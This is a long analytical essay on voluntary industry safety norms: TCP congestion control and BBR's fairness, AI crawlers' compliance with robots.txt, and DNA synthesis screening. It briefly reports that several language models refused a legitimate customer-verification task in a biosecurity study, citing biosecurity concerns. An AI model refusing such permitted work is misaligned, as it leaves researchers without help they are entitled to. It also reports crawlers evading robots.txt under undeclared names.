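The 1.22 comes from the way the window rises and falls. Suppose it climbs to W packets, halves, and climbs back by one packet per round trip. The climb takes W/2 round trips with an average window of ¾W packets, so the sender transmits ⅜W² packets per cycle. One of them is lost, so the loss rate p is 8/(3W²). Solving for W and taking three-quarters of it shows that the sender transmits an average of √(3/2)/√p, or 1.22/√p, packets per round trip.

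Suppose a sender uses packets of 1,460 bytes (11,680 bits) on a connection with a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a loss rate of 0.01 percent. The first factor is 116,800 bits per second and the second is 122, so the sender can send about 14 million bits per second (14 Mbit/s). At a loss rate of 1 percent, it can send about 1.4 Mbit/s.

These figures are rough. The model assumes light to moderate losses, a sender that always has data waiting and a receiver that can keep up. In a mailing-list message, *TCP Congestion Avoidance*, Johnson (2006) quotes a constant of about 0.7, which would lower the 14 Mbit/s estimate to 8 Mbit/s.

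A sender that does not slow down when packets go missing can get nearly all of a 100 Mbit/s path if the losses come from a noisy radio link. That is seven times as much as before, and it harms nobody. On a crowded link, the gain comes out of other senders' share. If ten senders with the packet size and round-trip time above share a 100 Mbit/s link and all follow the norm, each gets 10 Mbit/s. If one transmits at a steady 80 Mbit/s regardless of losses, the other nine split the remaining 20 and get 2.2 each. By the formula, they slow to that rate when about 0.4 percent of packets are lost. The sender that broke the norm therefore gets eight times an equal share and only has to resend about four packets in every thousand. If all ten did this, they would send 800 Mbit/s into the link and the router would drop seven packets in eight.

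### How the norm reached newcomers

The norm spread when the public came online in the 1990s, even though breaking it was very tempting and carried no penalty. Newcomers followed it because their computers came with congestion control.

*How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* attributes the quick repair of the 1980s partly to how few systems had to change. Jacobson and Karels could test ideas by altering the code on a couple of machines, without changing anything inside the network, and only a few operating systems then needed the new version. After that, the size of the founding group hardly mattered. A company that put its first web server online ten years later did not need to know about congestion collapse, because its operating system came with the fix switched on. To break the norm, the company would have had to rewrite part of that system. Most programmers who could do that had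 learned from the same textbooks and from the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body where engineers agree on how the internet should work.

Copied code seems to have carried the norm better than written instructions did. In the mid-1990s, versions of TCP that programmers had written from scratch tended to have much worse congestion problems than those descended from Berkeley's code. A few would have devastated the internet if everyone had run them. (Robots.txt, the rule for web crawlers, has no default of this kind behind it.)

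The default even came to define what counts as fair. The formula gives a sender with a 50-millisecond round trip twice the speed of a sender with a 100-millisecond round trip, which is hard to defend on principle. The textbook chapter *Further Dynamics of TCP* suggests that perhaps the best we can do is call whatever Reno does "Reno fair".

Whoever controls a default can also revise the norm. Reno works badly on fast, long-distance links. At 10 billion bits per second and a 100-millisecond round trip, a sender needs a window of about 85,600 packets to fill the link, and takes more than an hour to recover after halving it. CUBIC, published in 2008, increases the window faster and cuts it by less. Linux made it the default, and Windows and Apple eventually did the same. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst), the IETF's guidance of March 2025, reports that a significant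 fraction of internet connections already used CUBIC before anyone submitted a draft specification in 2015. In 2023 the IETF put it on the path to becoming a standard. This looks more like revision than erosion, because networks had changed and the old rule wasted capacity. CUBIC is still a laxer norm, but it keeps the essential requirement that a sender slow down when packets go missing.

### Google's BBR

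Google departed further from the norm in 2016 with an algorithm called BBR. A BBR sender estimates the path's bandwidth and shortest round-trip time, multiplies the two to find how much data the path can hold, and tries to keep about that much in transit. The first version, BBRv1, largely ignored lost packets.

There were good engineering reasons for this. Radio links lose packets even when they aren't overloaded, and the formula shows how much speed the older algorithms lose when that happens. Reno and CUBIC also speed up until a queue overflows, which keeps queues full and delays everyone's video calls. But a sender that ignores loss also gets more bandwidth than one that doesn't, so BBR could both be better engineering and erode the norm.

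*The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra, Sun et al., 2019) tested which algorithms the 20,000 most popular websites used between July and October 2019, from five places on four continents. The test program downloaded a large page from each site through an artificial bottleneck. It discarded a packet, changed the available bandwidth, and tracked how many packets the server kept in transit from one round trip to the next. CUBIC ran on about 36 percent of the measurable sites and BBR on 22 percent (31 and 19 percent of all 20,000). Reno and its close relatives had fallen from 17 percent in a 2011 survey to below 1 percent.

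Coverage looks different by share of traffic. Mishra and colleagues estimated BBR's share of all internet traffic at more than 40 percent, using an analytics firm's data on how much traffic each large site generates. They assumed that all of a site's traffic used the algorithm they had seen in their test of that site. Google's own sites, including YouTube, accounted for 39 of the estimate's 42 percentage points.

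The most important departure came from Google, one of the largest senders on the internet. Under the cost-and-share argument, a large sender should be less likely to depart than a small one, since it suffers more from a congested network. But Google had engineers who could write a new algorithm and test it on a vast scale, while small firms mostly ran whatever came with their systems. The departure could also spread through defaults. Google offered BBR on its cloud service, and Mishra and colleagues suspected that small customers of such services were switching without knowing it.

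Another 9 percent of the 20,000 sites ran unidentified software that did not slow down after the test's single packet loss, though it might have after several. Most of these sites were customers of Akamai, a company that delivers web pages and video for other firms. On zhihu.com, a Chinese question-and-answer site, the window grew to a very high level and stayed there regardless of losses or bandwidth.

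In 2019 BBR seemed likely to overtake CUBIC. Four years later Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, repeated the survey with a gentler program, because most sites now blocked the old one. In Ohio, the test location where BBR was most common, its share of sites had fallen from 18 to 15.5 percent. Only 52 percent of the sites had been on the 2019 list, so part of the fall reflects changes in which sites were popular. Of the sites that used BBRv1 in 2019 and could be tested again, 86 percent still used it and 12 percent had switched to CUBIC. Cloudflare, which hosts websites for other companies, served many of the sites that switched, so one company's decision may explain much of the fall.

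Mishra and colleagues also listed the algorithms of nine sites that together generated 56 percent of traffic:

| Algorithm | Sites | Combined share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reno or CUBIC | Netflix, Facebook, Disney+ | 25% |
| BBR, versions 1 to 3 | Google, Amazon, Prime Video | 21% |
| Akamai's unpublished algorithm or a similar one | Apple, TikTok, Hulu | 11% |

These figures again assign each site to a single algorithm, although some sites use several. Apple's television service, for example, sent video with BBR and advertisements with CUBIC. Even so, the figures suggest that the often-repeated 40 percent is out of date. Most of the difference comes from Google's traffic, which was 39 percent of the total in the older data and 14 percent in the newer.

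Mishra and colleagues argued in 2022 that the spread of BBR would limit itself. BBR gets its advantage from competing with senders that give way, so the advantage shrinks as more senders switch to BBR. They calculated that beyond some point the remaining CUBIC senders do better than the BBR ones. If that is right, compliers and non-compliers could coexist indefinitely, like the careful and careless firms in Baniak and Grajzl's model. The 2023 survey fits the prediction but doesn't prove it. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still describes CUBIC as the dominant algorithm.

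### QUIC, where developers had to choose

QUIC, a newer protocol that Google introduced in 2015, is a good test of how much the norm depends on defaults. TCP's congestion control is part of the operating system, but QUIC's is part of the application, so each developer has to write it again and can easily write something else.

Mishra and Leong (2023), in *Containing the Cambrian Explosion in QUIC Congestion Control*, examined 11 open-source versions of QUIC, from companies including Facebook, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Alibaba. Most of the developers chose to reimplement standard algorithms. All 11 versions offered CUBIC, seven offered Reno and four offered BBR. Mishra and Leong consider this unsurprising, because engineers have had years to learn how these algorithms behave. The norm apparently persisted through professional habit where the default no longer sustained it, although the standard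 algorithms now include BBR, which began as a departure from the norm.

The copies were not always faithful, which a survey that counted only the names of algorithms would have missed. Mishra and Leong ran each one against its Linux counterpart for two minutes at a time and scored how closely its speed and delay matched, from 0 to 1. Scores for CUBIC ranged from 0 to 0.95. Some of the poor copies took an unfair share of the link. In several cases the developers could have fixed the problem by adjusting a few settings. Some deviations came from TCP features that the developers had left out.

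### Does BBR take more than its share?

Most researchers agree that the first version did. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, tested a model by Ranysha Ware and others in which the share of a link that BBRv1 takes is roughly

½ + 1/(2X),

where X is the size of the router's queue divided by the amount of data the path itself holds. (The full version includes small corrections for the number of BBR connections and for the moments when BBR pauses to measure the path.) With X = 4, BBRv1 takes about 62 percent. The number of competitors does not appear in the formula. One BBRv1 connection therefore takes about 62 percent from a single CUBIC connection and about 62 percent from ten, which are left with less than 4 percent each. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that the model predicted BBRv1's share to within about seven percentage points on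 average.

BBRv1 also caused problems for other BBRv1 senders. When several of them shared a link with a short queue, they kept losing packets at a high rate, and Duke and Fairhurst state that the algorithm failed the IETF's requirement on packet loss. Google has so much traffic that its own connections must often have competed with each other, so it had its own reasons to fix this. In 2019 it released BBRv2, which, unlike BBRv1, responds to loss. BBRv2 gave up bandwidth to competing traffic rather easily, and in 2023 Google replaced it with BBRv3, which keeps its share for longer. Other companies were slower to change, and most of the websites that had adopted BBRv1 early were still using it in 2023.

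The dispute is now about BBRv3. Sarpkaya and colleagues ran it against CUBIC and Reno on an American research network, with queues that held from one to 64 times as much data as the path itself. Against a single CUBIC connection, BBRv3 took close to an equal share when the queue was short and less than an equal share when it was long. Against Reno with a long queue, it took more than an equal share. Huston reports a much worse result from a workshop in 2024. On a 100 Mbit/s test link with a 10-millisecond delay, one BBRv3 connection exerted as much pressure as about 16 CUBIC connections, roughly the same as BBRv1.

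Sarpkaya and colleagues think another study also found BBRv3 dominating CUBIC because it used round-trip times of 100 milliseconds. CUBIC takes longer to recover from a loss when round trips are long. Long round trips can't be the whole explanation, because the delay in the test that Huston describes was short.

Wireless tests are just as mixed. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) reports that BBRv1 regularly achieved higher throughput than CUBIC and that BBRv2 yielded to CUBIC, while BBRv3 and CUBIC alternated, one rising to about 7.5 Mbit/s as the other fell to 2 or 3. In trials over the Starlink satellite network, *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet* (2026) found that BBRv3 did not consistently dominate downloads. When two BBRv3 connections competed, the outcome depended on which had started first. Google seems to have moved back towards the norm, though how far depends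 on the link.

No authority required congestion control to change. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that the deployment of new algorithms "is not, in fact, gated" by IETF publication, and give CUBIC and BBR as examples. Abreu, Bergeron and Aneja (2025) note in *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* that no single body decides which algorithm Linux uses by default. The IETF guidance is firmest about preventing congestion collapse. Under extreme and persistent loss, a sender should either stop or fall back to one packet per round trip and then slow down further. The guidance is more permissive about how algorithms share bandwidth. Developers who want the IETF's endorsement must have their algorithm tested against the standard ones, but it need not match them.

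### When breaking the norm gains little

The example of ten senders on one link may be unusual in practice. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) propose that competition between congestion control algorithms now rarely decides how much bandwidth a connection gets. Two connections compete only if they last long enough, their paths overlap at the bottleneck, and they wait in the same queue there.

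Brown and colleagues argue that this combination has become rare. Many internet providers add capacity before their main links are more than 60 or 70 percent full. They also limit each customer to the speed they pay for, and often keep customers' traffic separate. Most connections are so short that they finish before congestion control has any effect. Most data is video, which needs only a limited rate. Even streaming a video game takes 20 to 30 Mbit/s, less than many home connections provide.

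As a first check, the researchers examined a month of internet speed tests from June 2023. Of the 4,133 tests with enough data, they excluded those where the application or the receiver had limited the speed and those that seemed to use a mobile network. Only 35 were left, and most of these ran at a fairly steady speed. This support is weaker than it sounds, because they excluded a test if its application had held it back at any point, however briefly, and they acknowledge that such data cannot settle the question. They call the idea a hypothesis and propose an experiment that would send probes to detect competing traffic.

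If they are right, the norm may have lasted partly because senders no longer gained much by breaking it. In a small trial on a university network, Abreu and colleagues downloaded a file at 905 Mbit/s with BBRv1 and 860 Mbit/s with CUBIC, a 5 percent gain that came with longer delays. Some routers reduce the gain further by giving each connection its own turn, so a sender that ignores the norm mostly lengthens its own queue. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel, 2025) reports that BBRv3 and CUBIC shared a Wi-Fi link more fairly when the router managed its queue in this way.

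Brown and colleagues suspect that this protection has encouraged companies to write more aggressive algorithms, because such algorithms do less harm when providers keep traffic apart. They do more harm where the protection is missing, for instance when a large software update shares a home connection with a video call. Brown and colleagues leave open what happens on very slow links in rural areas and poorer countries. A router that divides its capacity fairly still cannot reduce the number of packets that senders transmit to it, so preventing another congestion collapse like the one in 1986 depends on the senders.

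## robots.txt: a rule for web crawlers before and after AI companies

Web crawlers also have a voluntary rule, but no operating system applies it for them. A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically, usually by following links from one page to the next. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to gather text for training models. A website lists the pages it wants crawlers to avoid in a plain text file called robots.txt, which it keeps at a fixed address. For example:

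```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names a crawler, here the one OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second is a request to stay away from the whole site, and the third makes an exception for the press pages. When two lines conflict, the one with the longer path applies. A site can also address rules to all crawlers. The file can't stop anyone, so the rules work only if the operator has programmed the crawler to fetch the file and obey it.

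### From a mailing list to a standard

Martijn Koster, who worked at the British software company Nexor, proposed robots.txt in February 1994. An MIT student had written the first known crawler only the year before, according to Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. Some crawlers sent requests so fast that they overloaded servers, and *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts that this happened to Koster's own site. Members of a mailing list about robots agreed on the rule that June. The original text described it as "not enforced by anybody", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining robots.txt*. Because an overloaded server is a modest harm, robots.txt is a mild example of a safety norm.

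The rule stayed informal for 28 years. In 2019 Google and Koster submitted a draft to the IETF, and Google estimated that half a billion websites relied on the file. The IETF published the standard in September 2022, with Koster and three Google employees as its authors. The wording softened before publication. A June draft (IETF, 2022) described rules that crawlers "are expected to obey", but in the final version, IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, crawlers "are requested to honor" them. Both versions state that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

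### Why search engines obeyed

Search engines lost little by obeying robots.txt, because most websites wanted to be found and blocked few pages that mattered to the engines. Ignoring the file was risky because there were few large engines and their crawlers were identified by name, so a site's owner could see in the server's records which one had ignored the file and block it.

Search engines also needed pages to list, and websites needed readers. Websites did not always like this exchange. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recalls news publishers who wanted to keep Google News out, expecting readers to come to them directly. Readers didn't, and some sites decided that opting out wasn't worth the lost audience.

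A search engine that obeyed robots.txt kept its own access to pages, so it had a private reason to comply. This differs from the cost-and-share argument, in which most of the benefit of good conduct goes to other firms. How well the engines complied is less certain. Kim and colleagues describe their study of the question as the first on a large scale, so the good reputation of early crawlers rests on little measurement.

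### What AI training changed

A company can train a model on a page without sending anybody to it, so the website pays for the crawler's visit and may get no readers in return. The website also loses its main threat, which was to withdraw its pages. When a site leaves a search index, its pages disappear from the results once the engine refreshes the index, but Fox points out that blocking a training crawler affects only future training. Existing models keep what they have already learned from the site.

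AI bots make up 13 percent of web traffic, and their visits rose by more than 60 percent in a year, according to figures from the data company 51Degrees (Benjamin 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*).

Websites responded by using robots.txt to block AI crawlers. According to Rijo, 5 percent of the 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot when OpenAI announced it in August 2023, and 35.7 percent did a year later. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three major collections of training text. In the year to April 2024, the share of text that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to about 5 percent overall, and to more than 25 percent for the most important domains.

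That gave developers a much stronger reason to ignore robots.txt. A developer that respected the file now lost access to a quarter of some of the best material, while a competitor that ignored it could use all of that material. Crawlers had complied for twenty years without facing this incentive.

Recent counts of blocking depend heavily on who is counting:

- AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt it could retrieve, 16.8 percent blocked GPTBot.
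- IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news industry, gives 41.3 percent for the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. AnswerIndex has 17.8 percent for the same crawler.
- The scraping company Zyte, in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports that nearly four in ten top sites are closed to well-behaved AI crawlers.

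AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2 percent of sites blocked GPTBot. It had counted sites that denied access to their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers, but the standard allows crawlers to collect everything from such sites.

AnswerIndex also found that only 6.7 percent of sites blocked the crawler that OpenAI uses for search. Websites are much more willing to allow a crawler that might bring them visitors than one that only collects training data, as one would expect if the loss of mutual benefit caused the trouble.

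### Which crawlers comply

Blocking figures show what websites want but not whether crawlers comply. To test compliance, Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt file on one busy university website every two weeks in early 2025. The first version allowed almost everything, the second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third limited crawlers to a single directory, and the last banned them from the whole site. Eight crawlers, most of them from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions. Under the total ban, the researchers scored each crawler by the share of its requests that were for robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch.

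Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, from an average of 0.62 for the delay to 0.31 for the single directory and 0.26 for the total ban. The averages hide large differences:

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey? | Score, one directory allowed | Score, total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 0.31 | 1.00 |
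| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Headless Chrome | Unidentified | Unknown | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The declared crawlers of Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI stayed out when the site banned them, so it is wrong to say that AI companies ignore robots.txt, at least for these crawlers in early 2025. In a smaller test that Kim and colleagues describe, six of seven AI crawlers also obeyed, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, did not obey, and its operator had made no such promise. But Applebot's score shows that a crawler may not obey even when its operator has promised that it will. Headless Chrome, an ordinary browser running without a screen, had the worst result. Scrapers often use it instead of a named crawler.

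Search-engine crawlers averaged only 0.19 under the total ban, compared with 0.77 for AI training crawlers, although four of the five search crawlers with individual scores got more than 0.9. The averages seem to reverse the historical pattern, but a few busy search crawlers must account for the low one, possibly including some that the university had exempted.

The scores have other limitations. They come from one website, and impostors may be responsible for some of the bad behaviour, because anyone can send requests under another crawler's name. Some crawlers may also have used an old copy of robots.txt. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in the total-ban experiment never fetched the file during those two weeks, although the standard advises against relying on a copy more than 24 hours old.

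More recent data suggest that AI companies' crawlers check robots.txt often, even though these checks are a small share of their requests. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, and that only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. The data come from ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publishers' properties. That share is about 1.5 million requests, or 50,000 a day. Across 50 properties, this averages about 1,000 checks a day for each, far more than the standard requires. The figure can't show whether the crawlers then followed the file's rules.

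A website can't name a crawler in robots.txt if the crawler hides its identity. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare found that the requests came under undeclared names and from changing networks. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in such findings. If the report is right, we can learn little about Perplexity's behavior from its declared crawler, and the same could be true of other companies.

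### The crawler operators' case

AI companies reply that they are indexing the public web as search engines always have. They can add that robots.txt was a way to manage server load, and that a file written with search in mind doesn't determine what else a company may do with a page. Even in search, the file controls only which pages a crawler fetches, so Google can list a page its crawler is barred from reading if other sites link to it.

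This argument has some merit. A webmaster who allowed all crawlers in 2005 was thinking about search, and neither agreed to AI training nor refused it. The argument is much weaker when a site has disallowed a training crawler by name, because the company running that crawler may not fetch the page, whatever it plans to do with it.

OpenAI raised another problem in a position paper for a workshop on controlling AI crawlers, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. For example, a novelist can't edit the robots.txt of a forum where a fan has posted three chapters. This limitation is a good reason to want a better system, but it doesn't justify ignoring robots.txt.

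The sharpest disagreement now is over whether robots.txt applies when a chatbot opens a page to answer a user's question. The standard's example of a crawler is a program that follows links to build a search index. A program that opens one page at a person's request looks more like a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt. But the website's visitor is still a machine, and it may summarise the page so well that the person never sees it.

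ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher for such requests, was among those covered by a promise to obey robots.txt in early 2025. OpenAI later removed that commitment, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that by August 2026 the fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it. Fox finds that most fetchers of this kind ignore the file, whoever runs them.

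OpenAI's position paper credits the company with pioneering the use of robots.txt for AI opt-outs, so a firm that set the norm also narrowed it. OpenAI justified the change by who started the visit, not by any finding that such visits do websites no harm. This looks more like erosion of the norm than a revision based on evidence.

### Blocking, payment and law

A website can block particular crawlers instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. Its server, or a company such as Cloudflare that relays traffic between the site and its visitors, can reject their requests. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists lacked the technical knowledge or the control over their sites to use them. Active blocking gave stronger protection, but few sites had adopted it.

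Fox warns that Cloudflare's "Block" setting for AI training also keeps out the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for search. A site that wants to refuse training but remain in search results has to choose "Disallow" instead, which is a request that crawlers may ignore.

The security company DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites. It found that 65.3 percent of the sites stopped none of the bots and only 2.4 percent were fully protected (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, and its test was not limited to AI crawlers.

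Under the old norm, the crawler's operator bore the burden of restraint. Blocking moves that burden to millions of websites, each of which has to keep up with new crawlers. It also discourages honesty by hurting honest operators most, since a crawler that gives its real name is the easiest to block.

Payment could restore some of the mutual benefit, with money in place of readers. The Internet Licensing Collective pays publishers for content used in AI search, and Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). But an AI company has little reason to pay for pages it can take for free.

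The law might supply that reason, but the legal force of robots.txt is disputed, and Zyte reported in September 2026 that lawyers were still arguing about its meaning. The standard states that its rules are not access authorization, which makes it harder to treat ignoring them as a kind of break-in. Europe has gone further towards codification. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting preferences that websites express in machine-readable form. Most of the largest American and European model developers have signed, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), but signing is voluntary.

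### A common signal for AI training

The IETF has spent nearly two years developing a more precise way for websites to say how they want their content used. Its AI Preferences group is defining categories of use, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a new line in robots.txt where a site could state which categories it accepts. Cooper reports that the group has nearly agreed on what counts as AI training and has provisionally agreed on search. It is still debating the use of pages to answer questions after a model has been trained, which is where much of the industry's interest has moved.

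Four large companies already back a shared way for websites to opt out of AI training. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft that lets a website name a purpose on the robots.txt line where it would normally name a crawler. One entry would then refuse AI training by every participating company, so sites would no longer have to list each new crawler. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year. OpenAI promises it "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun work without setting a date.

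The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks adoption by companies this large could make it the standard in practice. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects to a standard being set this way and to a default that, in his reading, permits training unless a site opts out. Meta has not committed to the signal. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. A company could therefore honour the signal with its own crawler and still train on a copy of the page obtained elsewhere.

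## Screening of DNA synthesis orders

Some large DNA synthesis firms have screened orders voluntarily for about twenty years, and their written rules have become stricter over that time. Screening means spending money to investigate their own customers and occasionally turning one away, whereas a company that obeys robots.txt gives up some web pages. A competitor that skips the checks can deliver faster and charge less, and many customers would never notice.

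### What the firms sell and what they check

Customers order DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. Many firms make only oligonucleotides, which are much shorter strands. Some sell benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

Concern about the sale of synthetic DNA grew in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies and officials responded.

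Screening covers the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any match. The company also confirms the customer's identity and checks the name against sanctions lists. Anyone who orders part of a regulated pathogen has to explain why and show a connection to a genuine laboratory. Vaccine researchers often need such sequences, so a match is only a reason to ask questions.

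Companies have largely had to decide for themselves which sequences are dangerous. Industry and advisory bodies have asked governments for a detailed standard for nearly two decades. No government had issued one by June 2026, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Two firms that both screen conscientiously can therefore reach different decisions about the same order.

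### How competitors agreed on a protocol

Blue Heron Biotech, which John Mulligan founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try Blackwatch, a program from Craic Computing in Seattle that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens on the US government's control list. Blackwatch didn't send anything to an outside database, which mattered because a customer's sequence can be a trade secret.

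Other firms soon had their own reasons to worry. A 2004 law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and its definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably covered the one used in the vaccine. Manufacturers feared that they might abet a serious crime by filling an order. Then in June 2006 the *Guardian* revealed that one of its reporters, using an invented company name, had ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. Scientists had helped the reporter make the fragment as harmless as possible, but the story showed that many companies did not check their orders. Epstein and colleagues think that firms probably took it as a warning of how badly one misused order could hurt the whole industry, which is the shared loss L in the cost-and-share argument.

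That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted common biosecurity practices and hoped to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium worked out with the FBI how a company should report a suspicious order. But it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. This could happen without any member defecting, because a norm that needs meetings, databases and updates also needs someone whose job is to maintain them.

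In April 2007, five German firms outside that consortium set up a rival group, the International Association Synthetic Biology. Under its draft code, software would compare each order with GenBank, NIH's public database of DNA sequences, and human experts would identify the closest match. Many companies already screened orders in much this way, but the experts were expensive.

In July 2009 the German group announced that it would publish its final code in November. Soon after, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper scheme in which software would check orders against a prepared list of worrying sequences and no human would analyse the results. This was faster but less thorough. *Nature* described the contest as a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already screened orders better than this, and by September the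 two companies had withdrawn the scheme.

On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol closely resembled the German code and required a human expert to review every possible match with a pathogen or toxin.

If two firms as large as GeneArt and DNA2.0 had pressed on, their cheaper check might have become the industry's standard, and smaller firms would have struggled to justify paying for more. Here the pressure to cut costs came from founding firms. It probably helped that they announced their plan openly, so critics could compare it with existing practice. A firm that quietly stopped paying for human review would have been much harder to criticise.

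The IGSC's written rules have since tightened. By 2017 members were screening against a common database of regulated pathogens, which the consortium had to update every year. In the 2024 version of the protocol, the consortium began moving towards checking shorter sequences. New knowledge explains at least some of this tightening. In 2018 researchers reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Specialists had considered this infeasible, and both industry and government began to reconsider their practices. New evidence thus pushed the industry towards more caution, whereas it had led NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA.

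### Why cheap DNA made human review a burden

The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the price of an expert's time. According to IFP, the genetic material for the 2002 poliovirus experiment cost $300,000 and would cost less than $1,000 today. In 2020, respondents to a US government consultation complained that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making oligonucleotides, because firms still needed expensive staff to follow up on matches.

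Checking the customer costs far more than checking the sequence. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £0.95 per gene-length order for the customer and £0.10 for the sequence. For orders the software flags, the figures rise to £73 and £0.53. Investigating a flagged order can therefore cost about as much as the customer is paying for it, an expense that firms avoid if they don't screen.

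Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could take over the routine part of customer screening. Five language models and two human specialists looked up the affiliations, email domains, sanctions status and past research of 41 customers. A human working alone took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost $14.04. When the best model gathered the information and a human made the decision, screening took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. On a $70 order, that cuts the cost of screening from 20 percent of the price to less than 2 percent. The model flagged problems correctly 90 percent of the time, about as often as the humans. Several other models refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns. The two humans were coauthors of the study. The profiles came from real researchers, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method would work on customers who lie.

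Sequence screening is already cheap. SecureDNA, a free system that began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them, so both stay private. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers free, open-source screening software. IFP concludes that no company can credibly call sequence screening too expensive in 2026.

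But a firm may still decline to pay the small cost of screening if it expects nothing in return. Nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so firms see little risk. If someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to the firm that made it unless that firm had kept good records. Apples sold under a shared regional name are similarly hard to trace to their grower.

### How much of the industry screens

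The available coverage figures seem to conflict. The IGSC's founders announced in 2009 that they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that the consortium has 36 members and about 80 percent of the global market. Yet Zakaria and colleagues, using IBBIS data, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that the public can identify.

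| Who | Coverage | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| The IGSC's five founders, 2009 | About 80% | Production capacity |
| The IGSC's 36 members, 2026 | About 80% | Share of the market |
| Providers with publicly identifiable screening, 2026 | Under 10% | Number of firms |

All of these figures could be right, because a count of firms gives a small reseller the same weight as a multinational. If 36 members share 80 percent of the market and some 660 other firms share the rest, the members average 2.2 percent each and the others average 0.03 percent, about a seventieth as much.

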